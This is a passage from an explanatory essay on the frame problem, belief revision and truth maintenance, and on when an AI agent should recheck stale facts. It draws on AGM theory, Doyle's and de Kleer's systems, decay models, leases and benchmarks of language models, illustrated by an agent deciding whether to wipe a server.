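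Rules about relevance don't obviously help, because what is relevant depends on what the robot is doing. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now clear. The robot therefore has to recognise the context before it can apply the rules. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, objected that recognising the context already requires picking out the relevant features, which depends on a still broader context, and so on without end.

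Fodor also attacked the assumption of inertia, that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle at a time when his fridge is on, so switching the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Whether most things stay the same therefore depends on how one describes them. The example is contrived, but an agent's notes can easily have the same weakness. "Server B has the most free space" becomes false when somebody clears server C, although nothing has happened to server B.

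McDermott, who helped devise the shooting problem, thought AI did not face this difficulty. He said most symbolic programs use some form of the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the program updates the facts that an action is supposed to change and leaves the rest as they were. The tea robot would update its beliefs about the cup and leave its beliefs about spoons unchanged. It would sometimes be wrong, but people also fail to foresee what follows from things they know, as beginners at chess do. Fodor replied that human fallibility doesn't explain where to draw the line between what to check and what to leave.

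Murray Shanahan, who had worked on the logical problem, and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a mechanism in which many specialist processes assess relevance in parallel. Their contributions come together in a shared "global workspace", so no central process has to go through everything, but each specialist still has to identify what is relevant to it. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considered the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original problem.

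McDermott seems right that an agent can do useful everyday work with some outdated beliefs, as long as its mistakes are rare and minor enough. Fodor's worry still applies to irreversible actions, where even one mistake may be too many. But an agent about to wipe a disk can ask what must be true for the wipe to be safe, which is an easier question than Fodor's about which of countless beliefs a change affects. The list of conditions to check is much shorter, although the qualification problem means that it will never be complete.

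### What language models change

Programmers don't write frame axioms for a language model. The model has learned from its training text that painting a chair doesn't move the chair and that moving a cup also moves the spoon in it, and it can apply this to cases no programmer listed. This removes much of the work of solving the logical problem, though models don't always apply what they have learned.

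In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on puzzles that describe a starting state and a series of up to 19 actions. The models had to work out what was true at the end. On one set of questions about crates, trucks and hoists, GPT-4o got 74% right. When Wu and Liu had it write out the state of every object after each action, using a separate model call each time, its score rose to 95%. The same procedure lowered the smaller GPT-4o-mini's score from 82% to 66%.

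The models' mistakes resembled problems described in the older literature. Their descriptions sometimes changed an object that the action hadn't touched, or left unchanged one that should have changed. They missed indirect effects, such as the lower block becoming clear when the block on top of it is lifted off. They also rejected possible actions by inventing extra preconditions, which Wu and Liu relate to the qualification problem. The comparison is loose, because these puzzles list every precondition, whereas the qualification problem is that nobody can write such a list for the real world. All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger, so the scores are probably out of date.

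It is harder to tell whether language models prove Fodor wrong. A model can connect any two things in its working text without a rule that links them, which looks much like the ability he thought no program could have. But it does so unreliably. Takase's agents often failed to apply a relevant fact that was already in their text, much as R1 failed to account for the bomb's location even though it had that information.

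Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, explains that Dreyfus thought part of the problem came from assuming that intelligent behaviour depends on stored representations of the world. An agent's memory notes are a list of sentences, unlike a language model's general knowledge, which no programmer wrote out that way. Somebody or something still has to decide which notes to re-examine after a change.

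Hidden events remain a problem for any model, however good its common sense. The puzzles that Wu and Liu used contain no hidden events, since their text lists every action. A model with a perfect score on them still couldn't infer from its notes that another team had started using server B on day 6. Common sense could give it a reason to doubt the note about the server, because shared servers tend to fill up, while a customer's date of birth doesn't change. But unless the other team sends a message, the agent has to check the server to find out.

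## Belief revision and the withdrawal of reasons

If the agent checks server B on day 9 and finds another team's jobs running there, it has to work out which of its other beliefs this affects, such as those behind its migration plan, its cost estimate or what it told colleagues about free machines. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem together since the 1980s under the name belief revision. The philosophers mostly asked what any rational change of belief should look like, while programmers built systems that store the reason for each belief and can withdraw the belief when its reason fails.

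### The AGM theory

The dominant theory takes its name, AGM, from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had previously worked on how legal codes change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, K, which also contains everything that follows logically from those sentences. It describes three ways to change K:

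- Expansion, K+p, adds the sentence p and everything that follows from K and p together. It removes nothing.
- Contraction, K÷p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K\*p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

K\*p = (K÷¬p)+p

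To accept that server B is in use, an agent first removes the belief that it isn't, along with anything that implies this, and then adds the new fact.

AGM doesn't say which beliefs to give up. Instead, it lists conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision should meet. The six basic ones are:

| Postulate | What it requires when an agent revises its beliefs by p |
|---|---|
| Success | The agent now believes p. |
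| Closure | The agent believes everything that follows from its new beliefs. |
| Inclusion | The agent adds only p and what follows from p together with its old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If p doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all. |
| Consistency | The new beliefs don't contradict each other, unless p contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | Only the logical content of p matters, not its wording. |

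Two further postulates cover two facts, p and q, that arrive together. The result should be the same as revising by p and then simply adding q, as long as q doesn't contradict what the agent believes after revising by p. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that the postulates describe rational revision, so people who break them don't refute the theory.

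The list is based on the idea of minimal change, that an agent should give up beliefs only when it has to, and then as few as possible. For contraction, AGM expresses this idea in a postulate called Recovery, under which someone who removes p and later adds it back should regain every belief they started with. Recovery is the most disputed part of the theory. In one of the encyclopedia's counterexamples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source mentions that she had a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

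This happens because the reader's original beliefs implied "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", and Recovery requires the reader to keep believing it. That belief also came from the novel, but AGM does not record where beliefs come from.

### When several changes are equally small

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, use an example in which minimal change doesn't settle what to give up. Someone believes three things:

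1. John was born in Portugal.
2. Pedro was born in Massaguassú.
3. John and Pedro are compatriots.

If compatriots are people born in the same country, Massaguassú must be in Portugal. The person then learns that it is in Brazil. Giving up any one of the three beliefs removes the conflict and keeps the other two, so no choice is a smaller change than the others.

AGM's main construction, partial meet contraction, handles this by first finding the largest groups of old beliefs that don't conflict with the new fact, here {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. It then selects the best group or groups and keeps only the beliefs common to all those selected. If the person has seen both men's birth certificates but heard at a party that they were compatriots, the best group is {1, 2}, and the person drops only belief 3. If beliefs 2 and 3 are both gossip, {1, 2} and {1, 3} are equally good, and their only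 common member is belief 1. The person then drops two beliefs, although dropping one would have been enough. Selecting all three groups would leave none of the original beliefs.

Gärdenfors proposed choosing the best groups with a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, in which a belief ranks higher the more useful it is for explaining and deciding things. A law of nature would normally outrank a single observation. Two people with the same beliefs can revise them differently because they rank them differently. The theory works with almost any orderly ranking, but as Almeida and Casals note, it gives little guidance on where to get one. An agent's designer would have to decide, for instance, whether a direct reading of a server outranks the company's inventory, and whether it still does a week later.

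### "I was wrong" and "it changed"

In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued that no single list of postulates suits every purpose. They distinguished "revision", which means learning something new about a world that has stayed the same, from "update", which means bringing beliefs up to date after the world has changed, as when a company raises Joe's salary by 5%.

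The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a well-known example of the difference between belief revision and belief update, in which there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. In revision, someone reports that there is a book on the table, and it follows that there is no magazine. In update, someone reports that a book has just been put there, and nothing follows about the magazine, because it may have been on the table all along.

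Revision and update treat the two initial possibilities, only a book and only a magazine, differently. Revision discards the one that conflicts with the report, which leaves only a book. Update changes each possibility separately, by just enough to make the report true. "Only a book" stays as it is and "only a magazine" becomes "a book and a magazine", so the magazine may or may not be there. Update therefore breaks AGM's Vacuity postulate. The report contradicts nothing the person believed, so under AGM they should keep every old belief, including the belief that the table doesn't hold both.

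An agent that confuses belief revision with belief update can do damage. Suppose the agent knows that the finance team has its data on either server C or server D, but not both. If a colleague reports that the data turns out to be on C, the agent can conclude that D has none. If the colleague instead reports that finance started storing data on C this morning, D may still hold the older data. An agent that treats this second report as a revision might conclude that D is empty and wipe it.

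The two cases also call for different repairs. Suppose that on day 1 the agent ran the same ten-minute check on six servers, including B, and found them all idle. On day 9 it finds that B is in use. If another team started using B on day 6, the check worked, and the agent needs to change only what depends on B being free now. If the team was already running a weekly job on B before day 1, the check missed it, so all six results are doubtful, as are any speed tests the agent has since run on B. Both explanations fit what the agent found on day 9, so it needs to find out when the team started using B.

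Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each sentence. "Server B was idle on day 1" and "server B is in use on day 9" don't contradict each other, so an update can add the second sentence and leave the first alone, while a revision corrects the entry for day 1. If a summary shortens the first sentence to "server B is idle", the agent can't tell from the two sentences whether the server's state changed or the first entry was wrong.

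### Limits of AGM

The belief set K contains everything that follows from it, so it is infinitely large. Levi answered that K represents what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it. But a program has to store and search its beliefs, and Almeida and Casals report that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case.

Closure also means that an agent with two conflicting notes would believe every sentence, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Takase's agents would have been in this position, since their documents contained both a corrected fact and an old banner that conflicted with it. Later theorists therefore worked with belief bases, which are finite lists of beliefs that are not merely derived from others. All other beliefs follow from the list and are lost when the entries supporting them are removed. A belief base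 can contain a contradiction without losing all its information, and an agent can repair it by removing the weaker entry.

The Success postulate is another weakness because it requires the agent to accept all new input, even when it contradicts what the agent already believes. If someone mistakenly emailed the agent that server B is free, the agent would have to believe the email over its own reading of the server. Several later theories drop this requirement. In semi-revision, the agent rejects new information unless it has more value than the beliefs it contradicts. In screened revision, the agent has a set of core beliefs that no input can remove.

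AGM also describes only a single change, whereas an agent on a two-week job may make thousands. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates for repeated revision. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) lists them along with the original eight. According to one of them, if new information contradicts earlier information, the agent should end up with the same beliefs as if it had never received the earlier information. This can discard too much when the earlier information has several parts. Suppose a report on Monday lists servers B and C as idle, and a reading on Tuesday shows that B is in use. Because the reading contradicts the report as a whole, the agent must also stop believing that C is idle, unless it had other grounds for that belief, even though nothing has cast doubt on it. Theorists have proposed many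 ways to adjust the ranking after each revision, and they still disagree widely about which are adequate.

Closed belief sets also don't show which beliefs depend on each other. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy and Bob now expects her not to, even though their belief sets had been identical. AGM can reproduce this difference by giving the two men different rankings, but recording the reasons is simpler for a program.

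### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Programmers were recording reasons before AGM existed. Jon Doyle introduced the method in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) and developed it in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes the program as a problem solver, which draws conclusions, and a truth maintenance system (TMS), which records each conclusion and what it was inferred from. The TMS treats a sentence such as "server B is idle" as a node with no internal structure, so it works equally well for servers and circuits.

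Each node is labeled "in" if the program currently believes it and "out" if it doesn't. A node can be out without being false. For example, if the agent doesn't know what server B is doing, "server B is idle" and "server B is in use" are both out.

The lecture notes *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* explain that a justification has two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out. A node is in if it has at least one valid justification. The out-list makes defaults possible, because a conclusion can stand as long as nobody has established a particular exception.

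Here is the version of the server B story in which the agent took its reading from a dashboard:

| Node | In-list | Out-list | Label on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The dashboard showed server B as idle | Observation, needs no support | | in |
| 2. The dashboard is broken | No justification yet | | out |
| 3. Server B is idle | 1 | 2 | in |
| 4. Wiping server B destroys nobody's data | 3 | | in |
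| 5. The plan may include wiping server B | 4 | | in |

On day 5, the operations staff announce that the dashboard is broken. This gives node 2 a justification, which starts the relabelling. *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, a short outline of the algorithm, sets out steps that here work as follows:

1. The TMS adds the new justification to node 2.
2. It lists node 2 and everything that depends on it, which is nodes 3, 4 and 5, and temporarily clears their labels.
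3. It looks for a valid justification for each. Node 2 has the announcement, so it is in. Node 3 has only a justification with node 2 on its out-list, so it is out. Nodes 4 and 5 then go out as well.
4. It checks whether any node that represents a contradiction is now in, and if so, looks for an assumption to withdraw.

The plan no longer includes wiping server B, and nobody had to search the agent's notes for affected entries. Node 1 stays in because the dashboard did show server B as idle.

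Suppose a colleague had also logged in to server B on day 4 and found nothing running. Node 3 would have two justifications and would still have one after the announcement, so the plan would stand. If the operations staff withdraw their announcement, node 2 goes out again and the other nodes return to their earlier labels without any new reasoning.

In step 3, the TMS accepts only well-founded support, meaning support that isn't circular. This matters for agents because they copy their beliefs from one place to another. An agent might copy "server B is idle" from a note into a plan, read the plan a week later and take it as confirmation of the note. In a TMS, the plan's entry depends on the note, so the entry can't keep the note labelled "in" when the dashboard reading fails.

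A TMS doesn't detect hidden events, however, and it can reject the wrong assumption when later evidence reveals one. On day 9, a direct reading shows that server B is in use, which contradicts node 3. The TMS traces node 3 back to its only default, that the dashboard isn't broken, and can restore consistency by concluding that the dashboard is broken. If the other team started using the server on day 6, this diagnosis is wrong. The TMS has treated a change in the world (an update) as a mistake in its earlier beliefs (a revision), because the network has no node for change. Adding "somebody has started using server B since day 1" to node 3's out-list fixes this by expressing the persistence assumption in Doyle's notation.

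### De Kleer's assumption-based version

Doyle's labels describe one set of assumptions at a time, so asking "what if the dashboard was right after all?" means relabelling the network. De Kleer ran into this when writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits, which have to compare many incompatible guesses about which part has failed. His assumption-based version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Server B needs four assumptions:

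- D: the dashboard reading was right.
- L: the colleague's login check was right.
- N: nobody has started using server B since.
- V: the manager's approval is still valid.

"Server B is idle" gets the label {D, N}, {L, N}, because either check is enough if nobody has moved in. The conclusion that the wipe may go ahead also needs the approval, so the system combines the labels of the two premises and gets {D, N, V}, {L, N, V}. It would delete any set that contained another set, since the extra assumptions would be unnecessary.

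When the dashboard fails, the agent stops assuming D but still holds {L, N, V}, which is enough to justify the wipe. The agent can see this without relabelling anything. If it then hears about the other team, it has to give up N as well. Every set of assumptions that supports the wipe contains N, so the wipe is no longer justified.

The label also identifies N and V as the assumptions to check before wiping the server, because they appear in every set and the agent has no fallback if either fails. The agent needs only one of the two checks of whether the server was idle.

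Contradictions cause fewer problems than in Doyle's system. Suppose a billing record implies that server B was busy on day 1. That record and the dashboard can't both be right, so the system stores the pair as a "nogood" and removes every set that contains both. It doesn't have to determine which one is wrong, and beliefs that don't depend on the pair don't change.

The drawback is that n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible combinations, more than a billion for 30 assumptions. De Kleer's system avoids listing them all by storing only the smallest sets that support each belief, though the labels can still grow large. A more basic limit is that both versions, and the newer agent memories that borrow from them, can track an assumption only if somebody has recorded it. Grigorev's agent depended on the state file listing only duplicates, but nobody had written that down, so no label would have changed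 when the agent replaced the file.

### Must a belief go when its reason is lost?

Truth maintenance follows the foundations view in philosophy, on which a belief is justified only while it rests on good reasons and must be given up when none remain. On the rival coherence view, someone may keep a belief without a record of its origin, as long as it fits with their other beliefs and they have no particular reason to doubt it.

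The philosopher Gilbert Harman made the best-known case for coherence in *Change in View* (1986). People forget where they learned almost everything they know, such as the capital of Peru, and on a strict foundations view they would have to stop believing nearly all of it. Keeping track of every reason would also clutter the mind. Harman discussed experiments in which psychologists gave people invented scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after the psychologists explained that the scores were invented, many participants still believed they were good or bad at the task. On the foundations view this is irrational. Harman thought that people don't keep track of such dependencies, so the participants may not have realised that the scores were their only reason. But he accepted that people should give up a belief if they think all their reasons for it were bad.

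Gärdenfors also defended coherence. He argued that keeping track of reasons takes far more effort than it is worth, and that ranking beliefs by entrenchment captures much of what a record of reasons would contain.

The argument that reasons are too burdensome to keep track of is weaker for software. An agent can store "source: dashboard, day 1" in a few words and keep them unless compaction removes them. The best argument for the foundations theory, though, is that beliefs can easily agree without independent evidence. By day 9, the agent's memory note, the migration plan and an email to the manager may all say that server B is idle, even though all three come from one dashboard reading. An agent that judges a belief by how well it fits with the others would find this one unusually well supported.

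A strict foundations approach would create a different problem, because it would require an agent to discard every belief whose reasons it no longer has. After compaction, an agent may have lost the reasons for much of what it knows, and discarding all of it would mean redoing days of finished work. The model's general knowledge, which comes from training, has no recorded reasons.

Theorists have mostly assumed that AGM's closed sets represent the coherence view and that belief bases represent the foundations view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees. Coherence theorists think that beliefs support each other, but they hardly mean to include beliefs like "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", which people hold only because they believe that the capital is Paris.

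In practice, the two sides disagree less than this suggests. If the agent knows that its belief about server B came only from the broken dashboard, Harman's rule and Doyle's system both remove it. They differ when the agent can't tell where a belief came from. For most work, it is probably fine to keep such a belief until something casts doubt on it, but before wiping a disk, the agent should still be able to identify a reason for the belief.

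### Do language models keep what still has support?

A language model has no in and out labels. Its input contains the original evidence, its earlier answer and a message withdrawing part of the evidence, and it has to work out what still follows. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction*, using ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families.

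In the simplest task, the model chooses between three candidates. It should choose the one with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9, C has 5, and B has priority, so the right answer is B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. The answer is still B, but now because B has the highest score. In a matching version, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change. Because the test includes both versions, a model can't do well by always repeating its answer or always changing it.

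Park and colleagues adapted three existing sets of puzzles in the same way. In bAbI, the model works out where a person is from reports of their movements. FOLIO and ProofWriter ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. In one ProofWriter example, Anne is blue and kind, and both blue people and kind people are quiet. If the fact that Anne is blue goes, she is still quiet because she is kind. Averaged over the ten models, the percentages of correct answers were:

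| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The first row is the clearest evidence, because every model could do the task before the withdrawal. When one reason was withdrawn but another remained, the models abandoned the right answer more than half the time. Writing a short explanation first helped a lot, but the models still failed in a quarter of cases. In the other tasks, some of the errors are on puzzles that the models couldn't solve even before the withdrawal. The 81.3% for FOLIO is less impressive than it looks, because the right answer in those cases is always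 "unknown", and a model that answers "unknown" after any withdrawal would get them all right.

Some errors look like misunderstandings of the word "withdraw". In their explanations, some models treated the candidate who had lost priority as out of the running and chose between the other two. A clearer message might prevent some of this, but telling the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy on answers that should not change by only 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for general advice to answer carefully. Larger models weren't reliably better either. Qwen3-14B kept the right candidate 17% of the time, and the smaller Qwen3-4B did so 29% of the time.

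Training on examples of the same task raised accuracy on answers that should stay the same by 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. Training only on the task of choosing candidates raised it by just 2 to 6 points on the other three, so the models may have learned the particular puzzle more than the general skill.

These models are far weaker than the ones companies now use for long jobs, so the percentages probably don't carry over. The test is also easier than real work in one respect, because a message announces each withdrawal. In STALE, a benchmark of agent memory, later observations invalidate a memory without mentioning it.

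If an agent too readily drops a belief that permits it to wipe a server, the worst result is usually an unnecessary check. But dropping a restriction too readily can lead it to wipe a server it should have kept. Suppose an agent must not wipe server C, both because it holds payroll data and because auditors need its logs. Somebody moves the payroll data and tells the agent that this reason no longer applies. An agent that makes the same mistake as these models would drop the restriction along with the reason, and wipe the logs.

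## When to check a fact again

A truth maintenance system can't detect that another team has started using server B, so on day 9 the agent has to decide whether its note from day 1 is still reliable enough to act on. How often it should check such a note depends on how quickly that kind of fact changes, how serious a mistake would be and how much effort a check takes.

### Knowledge and stakes

In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley proposed that people should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it. In one example, Hannah leads Sarah down a street on a hunch that their restaurant is there. It isn't, and Sarah can fairly complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know. Someone who doesn't know a fact can still act on what they know about its probability. On day 9 the agent doesn't know that server B is idle, but it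 may know that the server was idle on day 1 and that idle servers usually stay idle for about a month.

Stanley argued in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that whether someone knows something depends partly on what is at stake for them. His best-known case, adapted from the philosopher Keith DeRose, involves an old observation. Hannah wants to deposit her salary on a Friday, but the bank has long queues. She remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If the money isn't urgent, it seems fine for her to say she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If she has an important bill to cover and someone points out that banks sometimes change their hours, it seems right for her to admit that she doesn't know, even though her evidence is the same.

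The philosopher Jessica Brown objected using the example of a surgeon who examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the left kidney. Before operating that afternoon, she checks the patient's notes again. It would be odd to say that she doesn't know which kidney to remove before she checks, but she still shouldn't operate without checking. So knowing something may not be enough to justify acting on it when a mistake would be terrible. Hawthorne and Stanley could reply that with so much at stake she doesn't know until she checks, but that stretches the ordinary meaning of "know".

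Both sides accept that the same old evidence can be good enough for a low-stakes action and too weak for a drastic one, so an agent's designer doesn't have to settle their disagreement. The designer does need a way to work out when evidence is too old for a given action.

### A model of decay and checking costs

The computer scientists Dean and Kanazawa (1988), in *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning*, started from the problem that an agent may assume a fact lasts forever simply because it can't prove otherwise. They proposed using statistics on how long facts of each kind usually last. In the simplest version, a fact has a constant rate of change λ, and the probability that it still holds after time t is

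exp(−λt)

The average time until a change is 1/λ, which a company could estimate from its records. If it watched six idle servers for a total of 360 server-days and somebody started using one 12 times, the estimate is 360/12 = 30 days.

Suppose that acting on the fact when it is false costs L, and that a check costs c and always reveals a change. Without a check, the expected loss is the probability of a change multiplied by L. Checking therefore pays when

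(1 − exp(−λt))L > c

Solving for t gives the age at which the agent should start checking:

t = −(1/λ) ln(1 − c/L)

If c is much smaller than L, this is roughly c/(λL), so doubling the possible loss halves the age at which a check becomes worthwhile. If a check costs as much as the mistake, it never pays. For a check that takes one minute:

| Cost of a mistake | Check after, if changes come every 30 days on average | Check after, if changes come every 300 days on average |
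|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.2 days | 32 days |
| 1 hour | 12 hours | 5 days |
| 10 hours | 1.2 hours | 12 hours |
| 100 hours | 7 minutes | 1.2 hours |

On day 9 the note about server B is eight days old. With an average of 30 days between changes, the probability that somebody has started using the server is 1 − exp(−8/30), or about 23%. If wiping it by mistake would lose ten hours of work, the expected loss from wiping it without checking is about 2.3 hours, while a check takes one minute.

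The same calculation explains Hannah's two answers without changing the meaning of "know". If banks change their Saturday hours every 1,000 days on average, her two-week-old memory has about a 1.4% chance of being out of date. If a wasted trip would cost her $5, the expected cost of relying on that memory is 7 cents, too little to justify ten minutes in a queue. If missing the bill would cost $500, the expected cost is about $7, which may well justify the wait.

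The rate is often a guess, but a rough guess is usually good enough when the stakes are high. If idle servers last 10 days on average instead of 30, the limit for a ten-hour loss drops from 72 minutes to 24, but an eight-day-old note is far too old either way. Unreliable checks matter more than a rough rate. If a ten-minute look at the server would miss half of the changes, it prevents only half of the loss, and the agent might do better with a slower check, such as reading a week of activity logs.

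Strictly speaking, exp(−λt) is the probability that nothing has changed, and a server that became busy may be idle again by now. If busy servers become free at rate μ, the probability that an idle server is idle after time t is

μ/(λ+μ) + (λ/(λ+μ)) exp(−(λ+μ)t)

If servers are idle for 30 days at a time and busy for 10, the corrected formula gives an 84% chance that a server seen idle eight days ago is idle now, compared with 77% from the simple formula. After 60 days the simple formula gives 14%, while the corrected one levels off at 75%, the share of time that such a server is idle. An old note therefore eventually gives the agent no information beyond that share. The correction applies only to facts that can switch back, so it usually doesn't apply to the deletion of a file.

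Some facts matter continuously instead of at one moment. Suppose an agent uses a supplier's price list all day, the prices change every 30 days on average, and each day with an old list costs ℓ = 60 minutes of corrections. If the agent checks every T days, it spends c/T a day on checking. It also loses about λℓT/2 a day to old prices, because a change comes on average halfway between two checks. The total is smallest when

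T = √(2c/(λℓ))

If a check takes one minute, T is exactly one day. The agent then spends one minute a day checking and loses about one minute a day to old prices.

### When the rate isn't constant

A constant rate means that a fact is as likely to change in the next hour whether it has lasted a day or a year, at noon or at midnight. This is often false. The general formula, which the statistics tutorial *survival modeling* derives, replaces λt with the total risk accumulated so far:

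exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

Suppose teams start new jobs only on working days, on average once every 20 working days per server. If a check on Friday evening finds a server idle, that result is still good on Monday morning, more than 60 hours later, because no one starts jobs over the weekend. By Tuesday evening two working days have passed, and the probability that the server is still idle is exp(−2/20), about 90%.

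When a fact has a deadline, the probability that it is still true drops all at once. If a security certificate expires at midnight, it is almost certainly valid at 11:59 p.m. and certainly invalid two minutes later. An agent that assumed an average rate of change would check too often before the deadline and keep trusting the certificate afterwards. Scheduled events, such as a weekly job on server B, work the same way. In both cases the agent only needs to compare the date in its notes with today's date.

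News can also make a fact doubtful before it gets old. Suppose an agent has noted that server B is idle, then reads an email saying that another team urgently needs a machine. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the team has taken one of five idle servers, and has no idea which, the probability that the team has taken B is 10%, as much doubt as three days of ordinary ageing would produce. *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) handles this with a single network of probabilities that covers causes and effects as well as each fact's tendency to last. An agent needs something similar, at least informally, because the email makes it less likely that B is idle without contradicting the note.

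### Leases

Sometimes an agent can avoid these estimates by getting a lease, which is a guarantee that a fact will stay true for a fixed time. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. Suppose a computer gets a ten-second lease on a file. During that time, the server won't let anyone else change the file without first getting that computer's approval. If that computer has crashed, the server waits until the lease runs out and then allows the change.

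During a ten-second lease, the holder can use its copy without checking, and if the holder crashes, everyone else is delayed by ten seconds at most. Longer leases need fewer renewals but can make others wait longer. The holder also has to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks. For example, it should count the ten seconds from when it sent its request, since it can't tell how long the reply took to arrive.

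The agent could get a lease on server B by reserving it until noon on day 10. If the company's scheduling software refuses everyone else's jobs until then, the agent only has to check on day 9 that the wipe will finish in time. A lease can also cover the short gap between a check and the action, when a fact could still change. But it works only if everyone who could change the fact has to respect it. An administrator who logs in to server B directly and starts a job would break the guarantee.

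An expiry date alone is much weaker, because a fact can change before that date. The internet's address system lets computers keep a website's address for a set period, but the owner can move the site before the period ends. Similarly, if a memory note says "recheck after seven days", another team can still start using the server on day 6. An approval that lasts until day 10 doesn't keep the server idle until then either.

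### When to reconsider a whole plan

Rechecking one fact takes a minute, while reconsidering a two-week migration plan could take hours. An agent that reconsidered its plan every morning would probably get little done, but one that never did would keep working on it even after nobody wanted the result.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque set out conditions for dropping a goal in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They begin with a household robot called Willie, whose owner asks for a beer. The first version agrees and then does something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed, and it brings the beer even after the owner says "never mind". After another repair, the owner asks for the last beer in the house. Willie fetches it, smashes the bottle and leaves. Its rules let it drop a goal that had become impossible, and smashing the bottle made this one impossible.

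In their theory, an agent with a persistent goal believes the goal hasn't been achieved yet, wants to achieve it, and keeps wanting to until it believes either that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. They also define a version in which the agent has a reason for the goal and may also drop the goal if it believes the reason no longer holds. Willie's reason for fetching the beer was that the owner wanted one, so "never mind" should have been enough for Willie to drop the goal. The agent on the migration job wants to put the database on server B because B is free and the manager has asked for the move, and it should stop if either of these is no longer true.

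Each condition depends on what the agent believes, so an agent that never checks whether its beliefs still hold will never stop. The conditions don't specify how often it should check. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this with a simplified version of Tileworld, a test environment for agent designs. *Introducing the Tileworld* describes the original as a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable world with adjustable settings. In the simplified version, holes appear on a grid, and the agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. The world keeps changing while the agent plans its route.

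Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which finished each plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents scored higher because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still fine. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents tended to do better, while the bold ones kept walking towards targets that had already disappeared. They also tested agents that reconsidered only after particular events, such as their target disappearing, and these did better than agents that ignored such events.

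The last design is probably the best model for long jobs. The agent keeps its plan by default but lists a few events that would make it reconsider, such as finding server B in use or learning that the manager has cancelled the move. Checking for these events takes much less work than replanning. The comparison with Tileworld is limited, though, because a bold agent there loses a few points when it is wrong, whereas a bold agent with a wipe command could destroy a database. An agent should therefore check the facts behind any irreversible step before taking it, even in a world that changes slowly.

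### Do language models keep track of elapsed time?

To decide when to check a fact again, an agent needs to know how old its information is. A language model has no internal clock, so if its text doesn't include dates, a reading from ten seconds ago looks the same as one from ten days ago.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether models check again when people think they should. Its dataset, TicToc, was built from 76 scenarios, ranging from published regulations, which rarely change, to stock prices, which change within seconds. In a typical conversation, a tool returns some information and the user later asks a question that depends on it. The model can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again. Each of the 1,864 conversations had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question.

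At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 on which the judges clearly agreed. They scored each model by averaging two percentages: how often it checked when the judges wanted a check, and how often it didn't check when they thought a check was unnecessary. A model that always checks, or never does, scores 50%.

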